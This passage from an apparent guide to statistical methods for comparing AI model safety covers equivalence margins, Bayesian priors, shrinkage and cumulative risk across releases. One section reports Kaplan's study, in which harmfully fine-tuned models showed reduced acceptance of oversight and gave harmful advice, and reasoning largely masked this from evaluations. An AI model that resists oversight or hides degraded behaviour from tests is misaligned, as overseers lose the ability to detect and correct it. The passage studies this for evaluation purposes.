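If *t*_L is above 1.645, the data rule out a worsening of Δ or more. If *t*_U is below −1.645, they rule out an improvement of Δ or more. The researcher claims equivalence only if both hold, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests uses a 5% threshold. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses stricter 95% intervals for both kinds of comparison.

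An equivalence test and an ordinary significance test can give four combinations of results. The examples here use separate prompts for each model and bounds of ±0.5 points.

| Measured failure rates | Prompts per model | 90% interval for the improvement | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0% and 0.8% | 2,000 | −0.29 to 0.69 | No | No |
| 1.2% and 0.6% | 2,000 | 0.11 to 1.09 | Yes | No |
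| 0.9% and 0.9% | 20,000 | −0.16 to 0.16 | No | Yes |
| 1.0% and 0.8% | 35,000 | 0.08 to 0.32 | Yes | Yes |

A non-significant result on its own can't distinguish the first row from the third. In the last row, the models differ significantly and are also "equivalent", because the difference is real but smaller than the bounds. Few developers would call a one-fifth reduction in failures negligible, so bounds of ±0.5 points are too wide here. (Bayesian methods use a similar range, the region of practical equivalence.)

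### Choosing a margin

A new model can pass or fail on the same data depending on the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, instead of a round number. For safety scores, a developer can consider how many more harmful answers a margin would allow. A margin of 0.2 points allows up to two more per 1,000 harmful requests. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) expect researchers to disagree about such choices and don't regard this as a flaw, as long as researchers state and justify their bounds.

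A margin in percentage points becomes more lenient as models get safer. After the ten runs in the example, the failure rate is 0.11%, and a margin of 0.2 points would allow it to almost triple. A limit on the ratio of the failure rates avoids this. In drug testing, as Tomek and colleagues describe, two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25. For the failure rates in the running example, the 90% interval for the ratio runs from 0.46 to 1.39, so it doesn't rule out a 25% increase. If two models are equally safe, ruling out an increase of that size with 80% power requires about 250 failures from each, which takes 25,000 prompts per model at a failure rate of 1.0% and 250,000 at 0.1%.

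Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for choosing a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to study. He acknowledges that this doesn't show that smaller effects are unimportant. With 2,000 separate prompts per model, this approach would give a margin of about 0.8 percentage points and let the failure rate rise from 1.0% to almost 1.8%. A developer with fewer prompts would get an even wider margin, so the approach rewards small tests, as the no-detected-harm rule does.

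Some AI evaluations choose margins this way. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points because that is the smallest margin its paired comparisons can support, and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action would have serious consequences. *CoVeR* (2026) also fixes a margin of 2 points in advance, close to the smallest effect its test can detect, but reports results for 1 and 1.5 points as well. Reporting several margins lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the margin chosen.

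The choice of margin sometimes affects the conclusion. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which compares compressed programming models, uses a margin of three percentage points, or about 16 of 542 tasks. It reports that its conclusions hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, which is a narrow range. The study justifies its margin on the grounds that three points is less than the smallest gain from moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter model (5.2 points).

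A margin chosen after the results are known offers much weaker protection, because the researcher can pick one wide enough to fit them. *PRISM* (2026) uses a margin of seven points that a reviewer suggested after the main results were in. All five of its comparisons fell within that margin, but the paper labels the analysis exploratory and says that nothing independently established a seven-point difference as negligible.

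Another weak way to justify a margin is to cite one from a different field. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its margin for an AI detector with the eight-percentage-point margin in a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia. The doctors who designed that trial were weighing treatment failures against the benefits of lower doses and shorter courses, so their margin doesn't help determine how many errors are tolerable in a detector, or in a model that answers harmful requests.

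Medical researchers have used these tests for decades, yet they often don't register or justify their margins. Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that only 3.0% of 266 older non-inferiority trials had stated the margin at registration, compared with 9.2% of 327 trials first posted in 2022 and 2023. Without a dated public record, readers have to trust that the researchers chose the margin before seeing the data. The review *Non-Inferiority Trials* found that nearly all published trials gave a margin, but only about half justified its size.

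### When a poor test makes two models look alike

Random noise makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass, but defects that hide real differences make it easier. The European Medicines Agency uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to detect a difference if there is one. An insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the chance of wrongly declaring them equivalent. It doesn't raise the chance of wrongly declaring one better, so researchers used to looking for improvements may overlook the problem.

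Safety tests can be insensitive to real differences between models. On a saturated test, the measured difference will be close to zero even if the new model is much worse on harder prompts. Errors by the judge can also shrink the measured difference. With the error rates that MLCommons measured for its jailbreak judge, a real worsening of 0.4 points would appear as about 0.18 points. Testing more prompts would then make the developer more confident that the worsening was within a margin of 0.2 points, when it was actually 0.4 points.

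The agency's preferred remedy is a trial with a third group of patients who get a placebo. If the trial can't distinguish the established treatment from the placebo, a finding that the new treatment matches the established one means little. A developer can similarly include a model that it has deliberately made less safe.

### Calibrating a safety test

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used this approach to test whether fine-tuning had changed how models behave. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, and the other was Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful, so the strength of the harmful influence was known.

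The tests covered three kinds of behaviour. Thirty questions, each in six wordings, tested whether the model declined chances to expand its own resources or influence (self-interest). Another thirty tested whether it accepted being stopped or modified (oversight), and 35 harmful requests from HarmBench tested whether it refused. Another language model classified the answers, and Kaplan measured how the share of acceptable ones changed relative to a model fine-tuned only on correct medical advice. Kaplan used a fine-tuned model as the baseline because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

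Kaplan first compared each model with itself. Every model answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. On self-interest, the sets typically differed by about three percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero for two of the 40 models and settings tested, the 5% expected by chance. The interval excluded zero for one of 40 on oversight and for none on harmful requests.

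Both sets of answers in this check come from the same model, so the comparison can't show whether the judge's biases change from one version to the next, as Li found they often did for coding agents. Kaplan did rescore the main results with a different judge, which agreed on nearly all of them.

Kaplan then calculated the minimum detectable effect at 80% power, which is again 2.8 standard errors. The table gives it in percentage points for some comparisons with little or no change.

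| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful data against none | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful data against none | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, correct advice against no fine-tuning | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

These limits are good enough to detect serious damage but much too coarse to detect the improvement in the running example. Reducing the best figure in the table from 3.2 points to 0.2 would take 256 times as many questions, or about 7,700, each asked in six wordings. A better judge would hardly help, since the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability.

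For comparisons with no detectable change, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For Qwen with reasoning and 75% harmful data, the interval for self-interest runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the bound is ±2.9. For Llama after correct advice, the bound is ±8.6, which is too wide to support a claim of no change. Kaplan compares the bounds with a reference range of ±5 points, but did not fix this range before the measurements. Readers can still apply a different margin to the published bounds.

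An earlier study, Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), was stricter. It tested whether methods that make a model cheaper to run also make its answers worse, and it fixed a bound of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale before the run. Storing a model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 16 passed this test. With 3 bits, ratings fell by 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics.

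### A change that appeared only with reasoning off

Qwen with 75% harmful data seemed to show no important change when its reasoning was on, but it did much worse with reasoning off. With reasoning on, its share of acceptable answers on self-interest fell by only 1.2 points, and the interval ruled out a fall of more than three points. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning and asked the same questions, without changing the model's weights, the share was 30.4 points lower than the comparison model's.

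| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Answers to new medical questions showed the same pattern. After training on 75% harmful data, Qwen gave harmful advice on 2% of these questions with reasoning and on 42% without. The model's internal activity, measured before any reasoning, had also shifted most of the way towards that of the model trained only on harmful answers.

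In a separate experiment with the 75% model, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) hid most of the change, reducing the shift from 20.9 points to 4.7. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, may also have hidden some of it, but the evidence is weaker. The written reasoning was about as acceptable as the answers, so the model did not seem to be planning bad answers and then concealing them. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training mainly affected direct answers because the training examples contained no reasoning. Reasoning may also allow the model's original safety training to take effect.

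The size of the effect may not carry over to larger models or to ordinary updates. Kaplan tested two small models after deliberately harmful fine-tuning, with a single training run for most proportions of harmful data. In the comparisons with reasoning on, results also differed by up to three points between servers, and the bound of ±2.9 doesn't include that variation. But all of this noise is far too small to explain a gap of almost 30 points between two settings of the same model.

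More questions would not have revealed the problem, because the change in behaviour really was small with reasoning on. Lakens points out that a finding of equivalence holds only for the way the researchers measured the effect. A developer that claims a new model is no less safe therefore has to state the reasoning setting it used, and should test the others that users can choose. It can treat each setting as a category in Zhang and colleagues' procedure and release the model only if it passes in all of them. In Kaplan's experiment, the test with reasoning off would have blocked the release.

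## Bayesian estimates of small changes

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that a particular new model is safer than the old one, but it requires the developer to state how plausible different failure rates were before the test. Significance and non-inferiority tests limit how often a developer makes certain mistakes over many comparisons, but they don't give this probability.

### From prior to posterior

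The developer's statement about plausible failure rates is the prior, a probability distribution over all possible rates. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data at each rate. Multiplying the two and rescaling the product to add up to 1 gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each rate is after the test.

For counts of safe and unsafe answers, the usual choice is the beta-binomial model. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide to statistics for comparing language systems, lists it for scores such as accuracy. The prior is a beta distribution, with a density proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1) for a failure rate *p*. The likelihood of *x* failures on *n* prompts is proportional to *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*). The product has the same form as the prior, so

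posterior = Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

To update a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, the developer adds the number of failures to *a* and the number of safe answers to *b*. Beta(1, 1) is a flat prior, under which every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Starting from this prior, 20 failures on 2,000 prompts give the old model a posterior of Beta(21, 1981), with a mean of 21/2,002, or 1.05%. The new model's 16 failures on 2,000 prompts give Beta(17, 1985), with a mean of 0.85%.

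The middle 95% of the old model's posterior runs from 0.65% to 1.54%. This is a credible interval, so the developer can say that the true rate lies inside it with 95% probability, given the data, the statistical model and the prior. Wilson's method gave the same endpoints, but its confidence interval doesn't support that statement.

To compare the models, Bowyer and colleagues draw one failure rate from each posterior, repeat this thousands of times and count how often one model has the lower rate. In the running example, the new model's rate is lower in about 74% of draws, and the 95% credible interval for the improvement runs from about −0.4 to +0.8 percentage points.

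A 74% probability that the new model is safer contains almost the same information as a p-value of 0.50, although it sounds more encouraging. With flat priors and large samples, the probability that the new model is less safe is close to half the p-value from the quick approximation (here, 26% compared with 25%), so the 74% is no more conclusive than the p-value.

Flat priors also assume unrealistically large changes between versions. If each model's rate were equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, independently of the other's, the two rates would differ by 33 points on average, and the chance of a difference smaller than 0.4 points would be less than 1%. Few developers expect changes that large from a minor adjustment to a training recipe.

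Fisher's exact test corresponds to an even stranger prior, which assumes that one model performs perfectly and the other as badly as possible. Bowyer and colleagues cite Altham (1969) for this result. If the prior favours the old model, the probability that the new one is safer is about 69%.

### A prior that expects small changes

Suppose the developer knows from earlier runs that most changes to its recipe move the failure rate by no more than a few tenths of a point. It could use a normal prior for the improvement, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. This prior makes improvements and declines equally likely and puts about 95% of the probability on changes smaller than 0.4 points.

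For a prior with standard deviation σ and a measured improvement *D̂* with standard error SE, the posterior is also normal:

weight = σ²/(σ² + SE²)

posterior mean = weight × D̂

posterior standard deviation = √weight × SE

In the example, the weight is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.089), or 0.31. The estimated improvement falls from 0.20 points to 0.06, with a 95% credible interval from −0.26 to +0.39, and the probability that the new model is safer is about 65%. This pull towards the centre of the prior is called shrinkage, and it is stronger when the data are noisier.

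The table shows how the answer depends on the prior when the measured improvement is 0.2 points.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimate, 2,000 prompts per model | Probability safer | Estimate, 35,000 prompts per model | Probability safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 points | 0.01 points | 54% | 0.07 points | 95% |
| 0.1 points | 0.02 points | 58% | 0.13 points | 98.9% |
| 0.2 points | 0.06 points | 65% | 0.18 points | 99.6% |
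| 0.5 points | 0.15 points | 72% | 0.20 points | 99.7% |
| Flat | 0.20 points | 75% | 0.20 points | 99.7% |

With 2,000 prompts, the prior largely determines the estimate. With 35,000, the new model is probably safer under every prior in the table, although the narrowest prior still cuts the estimate by two-thirds. Pairing also helps. If both models answer the same prompts and the standard error is 0.20 points, the prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.10 points and a 76% probability that the new model is safer.

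A prior in percentage points stops making sense as models get safer. At the failure rate of 0.11% after ten runs, this one would put almost 30% of its probability on improvements larger than the failure rate. A prior on the logarithm of the risk ratio avoids this problem. If its standard deviation is 0.2, about two-thirds of changes multiply the failure rate by between 0.82 and 1.22. With that prior, the estimate in the running example is a 6% fall in failures instead of 20%.

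### Why shrinkage corrects exaggerated gains

Suppose the true effects of a developer's training changes follow the normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With 2,000 prompts per model, about one test in ten would be significant at the 5% level. The measured changes in those tests would average 0.74 points in size, while the true changes would average 0.23 points in the measured direction. Multiplying each measured change by the weight of 0.31 gives the correct average.

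The correction works even though the developer has picked out the significant results, because the posterior already accounts for the chance that a large measured change is luck. But it depends on the prior being about right. A developer who estimates the prior only from changes that seemed to work will make it too wide and shrink the estimates too little.

Shrinkage is also right only on average. In the running example, the true improvement is 0.2 points, but the shrunken estimate from a typical test would be 0.06. The shrunken estimate is usually too small for changes that are larger than expected under the prior. The developer accepts that error in return for much smaller errors on the many changes that have little effect.

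### Sharing information between categories

A hierarchical model estimates the prior and the individual failure rates together. Suppose the 2,000 prompts cover ten kinds of harm, with 200 prompts each. The model treats the ten failure rates as draws from one beta distribution and uses all the results to estimate that distribution. If the estimate is Beta(4, 396), the average failure rate across categories is 1%, and the prior has as much weight as 400 extra prompts in each category.

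A category with five failures then gets an estimate of (4 + 5)/(400 + 200), or 1.5%, instead of the observed 2.5%. One with no failures gets 0.67% instead of zero. Shrinking the estimates is sensible because if all ten categories had a true failure rate of exactly 1%, at least one would still show five or more failures in about four tests out of ten. For the same reason, a developer who reports only the most improved category will exaggerate the improvement, and shrinkage reduces that exaggeration.

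Hierarchical models can also have levels for prompts, judges and training runs. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute released HiBayES, a framework for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluation results. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) analysed two classifiers on many data sets at once. The joint analysis estimated the differences between them more accurately than the usual method, which averages the results on each data set separately.

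Sharing information between categories makes sense only if they resemble each other. If training damages the AI model's behaviour on one kind of request and does not affect the rest, the statistical model will treat part of the damage as random variation and pull that category's estimate towards the other nine. A developer should therefore also look at each category's raw counts, and may want to analyse the most serious harms separately.

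### When the prior decides the result

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend a beta-binomial hierarchical model for scores that combine several tasks. One of their examples, which compares two models on three tasks, shows how much a prior can affect the estimates. Both models get exactly half right on the second and third tasks, which have 10,000 and 20,000 questions. On the first task, which has only 200 questions, model A gets 100 right and model B gets 115. Model B is better, because its true success rate on the first task is 52.5% and A's is 50%.

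A bootstrap interval for B's average advantage ran from −1.0 to +5.9 percentage points, so it did not show that B was better. The Bayesian interval ran from 0.3 to 2.1 points, which correctly indicated that B was better. But Longjohn and colleagues had used priors that already favored B. A's prior was equivalent to about 2,000 right answers and 2,000 wrong ones, and B's to about 2,100 right and 1,900 wrong.

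Those priors already implied the conclusion. If both models had answered 100 of the 200 questions correctly, making their scores identical on every task, the same priors would still have given an interval entirely in B's favour, from about 0.3 to 2.0 points. If B had been given the same prior as A, the interval from the actual data would have been about −0.7 to +1.0, which includes zero. The example correctly shows that a prior can reduce the noise from a small task, but it provides no evidence that the method can identify the better model.

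For a safety comparison, a prior centred on zero is a good default because it favours neither version. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* advises researchers to state their priors clearly and, in most cases, to justify them. Publishing results for several priors, as in the table above, lets readers see how much of a claimed improvement comes from the test rather than from the prior.

### Estimating what happens over many attempts

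Hierarchical models can also describe how failures are spread across prompts, which matters when users can try again. Suppose each prompt has its own failure probability and these probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe answer in *k* attempts is

1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the beta distribution's probabilities add up to 1. With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.99, a few prompts fail nearly every time, and about 5% of prompts produce an unsafe answer at least once in 100 attempts. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 99, the failures are more evenly spread and the figure is about 50%. The average failure rate is 1% in both cases.

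*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits a mixture of up to four beta distributions to a handful of answers per task and uses it to predict results over many attempts. A simpler method treats the success rate observed on each task as exact, which would be dangerously optimistic for safety. If a model answers a prompt unsafely 1% of the time, five attempts will all be safe 95% of the time, and the simpler method would then predict that the model never fails on that prompt. Over 60 attempts, it would fail at least once 45% of the time.

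Their tests used reasoning problems, with 80 recorded attempts per task as the reference. The table shows each method's average error, in percentage points, when it used five attempts to predict results over longer horizons. The error is averaged over horizons from one to 60 attempts and over two measures: the probability that every attempt succeeds and the probability that at least one does.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Simple method | Beta mixture |
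| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace (competition mathematics) | 30 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Math (competition mathematics) | 30–53 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level questions) | 3,600 | 13.7 | 1.4 |

The mixture's advantage is in extrapolating to more attempts than were observed. On the two mathematics benchmarks, the simple method was more accurate when the data included at least as many attempts as it had to predict. Tironi and colleagues recommend a direct unbiased estimate in that case. The mixture's intervals were also wide, at 25 to 30 points on a 30-task test. Its accuracy may not carry over to unsafe answers, which are much rarer than mistakes in mathematics. With five answers per prompt, nearly every prompt in the running example would show no failures, so the data would provide little information about the shape of the distribution.

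### Practical equivalence

The probability that the new model is safer counts an improvement of 0.001 points as a success. A region of practical equivalence deals with this. The developer chooses a range around zero in which the difference is too small to matter, and calculates the posterior probability below, inside and above it. With a range of ±0.1 points, the running example gives:

| Data and prior | Worse by more than 0.1 | Practically equivalent | Better by more than 0.1 |
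| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 prompts per model, flat prior | 16% | 21% | 63% |
| 2,000 prompts per model, normal prior | 16% | 43% | 41% |
| 35,000 prompts per model, normal prior | below 0.01% | 12% | 88% |

The model that Corani and colleagues built for classifiers reports such probabilities. The psychologist John Kruschke proposed a stricter rule based on the 95% credible interval. The researcher accepts practical equivalence if the whole interval is inside the region, claims a difference if it is entirely outside, and otherwise makes no decision. Even with 35,000 prompts, the researcher would make no decision under this rule, because the interval of about 0.05 to 0.31 points is partly inside the region.

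The developer has to choose the region before seeing the data and base it on the same kinds of reasons as a non-inferiority margin, because using a Bayesian method doesn't justify an arbitrary range.

### Decisions by expected loss

A developer has to release one model or the other, even when the data are inconclusive. Under decision theory, the developer should choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the loss averaged over the posterior. Suppose the loss is the number of harmful answers to a million harmful requests. With the normal prior, the estimate of 0.06 points means the new model should give about 620 fewer harmful answers. If switching has no drawbacks of its own, the developer should switch, although there is a 35% chance that the new model is less safe.

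The expected reduction of 620 harmful answers is a net figure. Weighted by probability, the cases where the new model is safer contribute about 1,020 fewer harmful answers, and the cases where it is less safe contribute about 400 more. The developer may give more weight to each added harmful answer than to each one avoided. If it gives more than about two and a half times as much weight, it should keep the old model.

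Under the same assumptions, further testing can prevent at most those 400 harmful answers per million requests. Even a developer who knew the true rates could prevent only that many by not switching to a less safe model. The developer can weigh this limit against the cost of tens of thousands more prompts.

When switching models has downsides, the decision can also depend on the prior. If switching is worthwhile only when it prevents at least 1,000 harmful answers per million requests, the flat prior's estimate of 2,000 justifies switching, but the normal prior's estimate of 620 does not.

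A significance test would keep the old model in all these cases because it requires strong evidence before any change. That policy is reasonable if each change brings complexity or unknown risks, but a developer who uses expected loss has to state those drawbacks. The calculation can't account for anything the developer leaves out, such as a kind of harm that the prompts don't cover.

### Bayes factors and the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

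Some Bayesian analyses test the hypothesis of exactly no difference. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under that hypothesis, divided by their average probability under an alternative that spreads the possible differences over a prior. For a normal prior with standard deviation σ,

Bayes factor for no difference = √(1 + σ²/SE²) × exp(−½ × z² × weight)

where *z* is the measured difference divided by its standard error, and the weight is the one used for shrinkage. In the running example the Bayes factor is 1.1, so the data favour neither side.

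The result depends heavily on the width of the prior. If the developer uses a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 0.2, the same data give a Bayes factor of 13 in favour of no difference, which many researchers would call strong evidence. This happens because the alternative hypothesis now spreads most of its probability over changes of several points, so it predicts the data much less well. Yet the estimated improvement under the wide prior is nearly 0.2 points. A vague prior therefore does little harm when estimating a change, but it can seriously mislead a test of whether one exists.

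The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox shows how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. The table gives the Bayes factor for a result just significant at the 5% level, using a prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

| Prompts per model | Measured difference | Bayes factor for no difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 0.59 points | 0.7 |
| 35,000 | 0.14 points | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 0.026 points | 2.2 |
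| 100 million | 0.003 points | 22 |

In the last row, a significance test rejects "no difference", but the Bayes factor favours it by 22 to 1. The significance test measures only how unusual the result would be if the models were equally safe, while the Bayes factor compares this with how unusual it would be if changes were typically around 0.2 points. A difference of 0.003 points would be unusual in the first case but far more unusual in the second.

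When a real change is tiny, a Bayesian test can favour exact equality, even though this is almost never true of two different sets of weights. If a developer's gains come in small steps, a posterior for the size of the change is more useful than a Bayes factor for whether there was a change.

### Related prompts and single runs

A posterior is only as good as the model behind it. The 65% probability assumes that the prompts are unrelated and that the claim is about these two checkpoints. If neither is true, the uncertainty is larger:

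| Claim and data | Standard error | Probability safer, flat prior | Probability safer, normal prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This checkpoint, 2,000 unrelated prompts | 0.30 points | 75% | 65% |
| This checkpoint, 200 requests in ten versions each | 0.57 points | 64% | 55% |
| The recipe, one run each, unrelated prompts | 0.52 points | 65% | 56% |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.3 between versions, as in the earlier example, and the third assumes a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs. In both cases, the normal prior now leaves the developer's probability close to its starting value of 50%.

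Bowyer and colleagues use a hierarchical model for groups of related prompts. Each group has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate, and a parameter *d* controls how much the groups differ. Two labels from the same group have a correlation of 1/(*d* + 1), so a correlation of 0.3 means *d* is about 2.3. The model estimates *d* from the data. In their simulations, it was the only method tested whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size.

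*LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of a version of Google's Gemini for teaching, applies the same principle to people. Each participant used each system several times, and each expert assessed each system several times. The analysis used Bayesian hierarchical regressions so that these repeated judgements would not make the results look more certain than they were.

If a developer has only one run of each recipe and no data from earlier runs, the posterior for variation between runs is the same as the prior.

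### Stopping when the result looks good

A developer can add prompts in batches and look at the results after each batch. Many Bayesians argue that this is harmless, because the posterior depends on the data and the prior, not on why the test ended. If the changes tested follow the prior, claims made with 95% probability will be right at least 95% of the time, no matter when the developer stops.

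The guarantee is of little use with flat priors, because they don't describe real training changes. Suppose two models are equally safe and the developer compares them after every 2,000 prompts per model, up to 20,000. If the developer stops as soon as the flat-prior probability of an improvement passes 95%, it will wrongly claim an improvement about 17% of the time. With a single check, it would do so 5% of the time.

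A prior centred on zero makes early false claims rarer. After 2,000 prompts, the measured improvement would have to be about 0.88 points to reach a probability of 95%, compared with 0.49 points under the flat prior. This protection depends on the prior being realistic.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian framework for scoring language models, recommends collecting more samples until the credible intervals reach a preset width. This rule is safer because a good result is no longer the reason to stop. A developer using flat priors would need about 69,000 prompts per model to estimate the improvement in the running example to within 0.1 points either way.

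The rule introduces some bias when failures are rare. Intervals are narrower when a model has failed less often, so a lucky series of safe answers can end the test early. Also requiring a minimum number of prompts reduces this problem.

### Bowyer and colleagues' paired method

For two models tested on the same prompts, Bowyer and colleagues imagine that each model has a hidden score on each prompt and succeeds if the score is above zero. The two scores can be correlated. The method then works in three steps:

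1. Draw 10,000 combinations of two success rates and a correlation from the prior. The prior is flat for the rates and favours positive correlations.
2. Weight each combination by the probability that it would produce the observed numbers of prompts on which both models succeeded, both failed, or only one succeeded.
3. Draw again from the 10,000 combinations in proportion to their weights, and calculate the difference between the two rates in each.

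Arawjo found that this method deteriorates beyond about 125 test items, probably because, as the amount of data grows, fewer of the combinations drawn from the prior in the first step are close to the right answer. In the running example, on average fewer than one of the 10,000 combinations would have both failure rates inside their 95% credible intervals. The third step would then select the same few combinations repeatedly, and the result could be wrong and falsely precise.

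If so, the problem is in the computation, and more efficient sampling should fix it. The method was also meant for small tests. But a developer who ran the published code unchanged on 2,000 prompts could get a misleading answer.

The prior on the correlation is another weakness when comparing successive versions of one model. If one version has 20 failures and the other has 16, with ten in common, the correlation between their hidden scores is about 0.9. The prior assigns only about a 2% probability to correlations above that.

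A simpler paired analysis avoids sampling from the prior. The developer gives the four possible outcomes on a prompt (both safe, both unsafe, fixed or broken) a flat Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. With ten fixes and six breaks, the probability that the new model is safer is then P(Beta(11, 7) > ½), or 83%. With four fixes and no breaks it is 97%, although the exact McNemar's test gives p = 0.125. The flat prior again does not shrink the estimate, so four lucky prompts can make an improvement look nearly certain.

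### Arawjo's case for frequentist methods

Arawjo's *evalstats*, a package for analysing AI evaluations, uses frequentist methods, which judge a procedure by how often it errs over repeated use. Arawjo gives four reasons for this choice: users may find it hard to construct good priors, some of the Bayesian intervals tested were wider than necessary, many Bayesian methods need more computation, and several of the intended audiences expect frequentist results.

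Performance was not the main objection. For a single pass-or-fail score, Arawjo found that the Bayesian Jeffreys interval did about as well as Wilson's, and chose Wilson's for consistency. For paired scores on a rating scale, the software uses a Bayesian interval by default. On small paired pass-or-fail tests, Bowyer and colleagues' method detected slightly more of the real differences than the frequentist method Arawjo chose (24% against 20%), but gave more false alarms (2.3% against 1.2%).

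Bowyer and colleagues answered the objections about computing and priors in 2025. Their slowest analysis took 200 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time it takes to run a test. They used flat priors so that the data determine the result, and they checked what happens when the true scores come from a different distribution than the prior assumes. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide with little data, but this problem disappeared fairly quickly as the data grew, and coverage generally stayed at least as good as with the normal approximation.

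That answer is convincing for small tests with ordinary scores. It is weaker for rare failures, because the distributions they tried had average failure rates of at least 17%, and the lowest fixed rate they tried was 5%. A flat prior acts like two extra prompts, one of which the model failed. This hardly matters with 20 failures, but with two failures on 2,000 prompts it raises the estimated rate from 0.10% to 0.15%.

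With flat priors, Bayesian methods also lose their main advantage for small improvements, which is correcting exaggerated gains, because their estimates are nearly the same as the frequentist ones. An informative prior does correct these gains, but Arawjo's first objection then applies fully, because someone has to decide how large the effects of training changes usually are. A developer can base that decision on a long record of past runs, but an outside evaluator who sees only two models usually lacks such evidence and should report how the conclusion changes under several priors.

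## Evaluating a long sequence of training runs

Besides providing a prior, a record of past runs can reveal changes too small to detect from one version to the next. These changes can be obvious over ten versions, as long as the developer compares the right versions and measures them all in the same way.

### Ten improvements that single tests miss

Suppose the developer in the running example tests every version on 2,000 prompts. The developer can compare each new version with the previous one or with the original model.

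| Run | True failure rate | Power against the previous version | Power against the original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.64% | 9% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.51% | 8% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.33% | 7% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 6% | 97% |

If the developer compares each of the ten new versions only with the one before it, it should expect fewer than one significant result on average. Nearly half the time, none of the comparisons would be significant, even though the failure rate has fallen by almost 90% overall. Comparing the tenth version directly with the original would detect that fall 97% of the time.

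This comparison doesn't show which of the ten runs helped. A developer that wants to keep only the useful changes still needs a large test for each change.

Testing the original model again alongside the last version measures the total improvement more precisely than adding up the ten measured improvements. If each comparison uses fresh prompts for both models, the errors from all ten accumulate in the sum. The total improvement of 0.89 percentage points then has a standard error of 0.63 points, so it is not significant. Testing the first and last versions directly gives a standard error of 0.23 points.

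### Twenty small losses

Small losses accumulate in the same way. If a developer allows the failure rate to rise by up to 0.1 percentage points in each release, 20 releases can raise it from 1.0% to 3.0%.

Suppose the rate does rise by 0.1 points with each release, and the developer tests each release for a significant decline from the previous one, using 2,000 fresh prompts per model. Each test has only a 4–5% chance of detecting the decline, so about two times in five the developer would see no warning in all 20 releases. Comparing the last model with the first would almost certainly detect the change.

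A non-inferiority test offers more protection because it passes a model that is worse by the full margin at most 5% of the time, but it passes models with smaller losses more often. With a margin of 0.1 points and 122,000 prompts per model, a version that is 0.05 points worse than a 1.0% baseline passes about a third of the time. If every candidate is 0.05 points worse than the current model, about 75 candidates would produce 20 releases and double the failure rate to 2%. All 20 approvals would be correct under the rule, because each release is worse than the previous one by less than the margin.

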